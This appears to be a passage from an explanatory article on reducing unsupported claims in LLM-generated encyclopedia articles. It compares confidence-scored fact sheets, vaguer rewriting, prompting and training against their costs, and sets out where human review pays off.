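Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 for information and "born in England" scores 0.28, so changing London to England keeps about 70% of the information in the claim.

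Goren and colleagues timed the method on ten biographies written by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. An "unsupported" claim here is one that Wikipedia contradicts or doesn't support.

| Setting | Unsupported claims | Information kept | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning | 80.9% | 100% | 109 s |
| High reasoning | 79.3% | 100% | 231 s |
| Low reasoning, threshold 20 | 76.0% | 92.3% | 281 s |
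| Low reasoning, threshold 50 | 70.9% | 83.6% | 281 s |
| Low reasoning, threshold 80 | 64.2% | 75.8% | 281 s |

Extra reasoning took two more minutes and changed little. The highest threshold took nearly three more minutes and lowered the unsupported share by about 17 percentage points, but it also removed a quarter of the information. The tradeoff was much worse for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which kept only 35.9% of its information at the same threshold, because a weaker model has less information left once its guesses are removed.

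In the last row of the table, every remaining claim had a confidence score above 80, yet Wikipedia supported only about 36% of them. Some of the rest may be true but missing from Wikipedia. Even so, a fixed threshold, such as the 0.75 on LLMpedia's fact sheets, means little until someone has tested it against checked claims. Goren and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that gives the desired error rate on a labeled sample.

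Across five models, making claims vaguer lowered the average share of unsupported claims by 21% on biographies and 13% on a broader set of questions, compared with deleting claims at the same levels of retained information. On biographies, it also beat both merging five samples and Chain-of-Verification by about 16 percentage points. Nobody seems to have compared it with a fact sheet. It needs up to two extra calls for each uncertain claim, and a typical biography in the study had about 50 claims, so it would probably cost several times as much as a fact sheet.

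Asking a model to be careful takes less effort, but it may not work. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small model, Mistral-7B, could write biographies to a requested level of accuracy. When the model was told to include only information it was 90% confident in, 3.8% of its biographies had at least 90% of their facts supported by Wikipedia, compared with 5.5% without the instruction. Training the model on its own answers with the least certain facts removed raised the figure to 12.6%. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of the trained model's biographies contained only supported facts, up from none. Goren and colleagues also found that writing a threshold into the prompt had no consistent effect with the two gpt-oss models.

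Training could also improve fact sheets directly. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a model that learns to list claims with confidence scores that match how often it is right, and leaves out the uncertain ones. The result is close to a fact sheet with tested scores, but the training requires access to the model's weights or a training service.

Counting an article's claims is a simpler way to measure its detail, but *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) points out that the count doesn't measure how informative the claims are. Ten statements about a school's city, country and continent are less useful to a reader than three about its founder, curriculum and closure.

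### Choosing by subject

A fact sheet makes little difference for well-known subjects. At hop 1, where 4% of claims are unverifiable, the experiment's average reduction of 44% would remove about one such claim for every six articles. At the original price, each claim removed would cost about half a cent. Checking the draft against Wikipedia is probably better value for these subjects because Wikipedia has plenty of evidence on them.

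At hop 6, where 43% of claims are unverifiable, the same relative reduction would remove nearly two unverifiable claims per article, at a cost of less than a twentieth of a cent per claim removed. The possible benefit is therefore about ten times as large for obscure subjects, but it has not been tested on them. A fact sheet would be most useful if the model could return a short or empty one and the article's target length shrank to match.

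A web search for an obscure subject may find nothing usable. At LLMpedia's failure rate of 28.2%, searching costs about 1.4 cents per successful search. That is still cheap for thousands of such articles, but less so for a million. One sensible approach is to write the fact sheet first and search only when the sheet is short or its scores are low.

Refusing to write about all obscure subjects would be wasteful. LLMpedia has 191,364 subjects at hop 6, and about half have a Wikipedia article. Assuming ten claims per subject, dropping all of them would remove about 420,000 unverifiable claims from the half with articles, but also about 550,000 that Wikipedia supports. Claims about the other half can't be checked against Wikipedia. Declining individual subjects or claims would keep more of the useful material.

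In medicine and law, an article can be too vague to use. For example, an article that calls a drug's dose "moderate" doesn't help a reader who needs the exact amount. Goren and colleagues advise against treating a vaguer text as verified. For high-stakes uses, they recommend checking sources, telling readers where the text has lost detail, and having an expert review it. Saeed and Razniewski tell readers of LLMpedia to consult authoritative sources when the consequences matter.

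A fact sheet can also save money on human review. In the experiment, with plain links and minimal reasoning, it cut false or unverifiable claims from 1.05 to 0.70 per article, among the ten checked. If software flagged every such claim and a person then examined each one for $1.50, the fact sheet would save about 52 cents per article on review, over 600 times its own cost. If it truly reduced the share of false or unverifiable claims by only half a percentage point, the bottom of the rough margin of error, the saving would still be more than 80 times the cost.

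There is no saving if the reviewer has to check every claim, as a medical article would require. A reviewer who checks only flagged claims would miss any errors that the software wrongly marked as supported and any errors in claims it never picked. At the same rate, checking all 50 claims in an article would cost $75, with or without a fact sheet.
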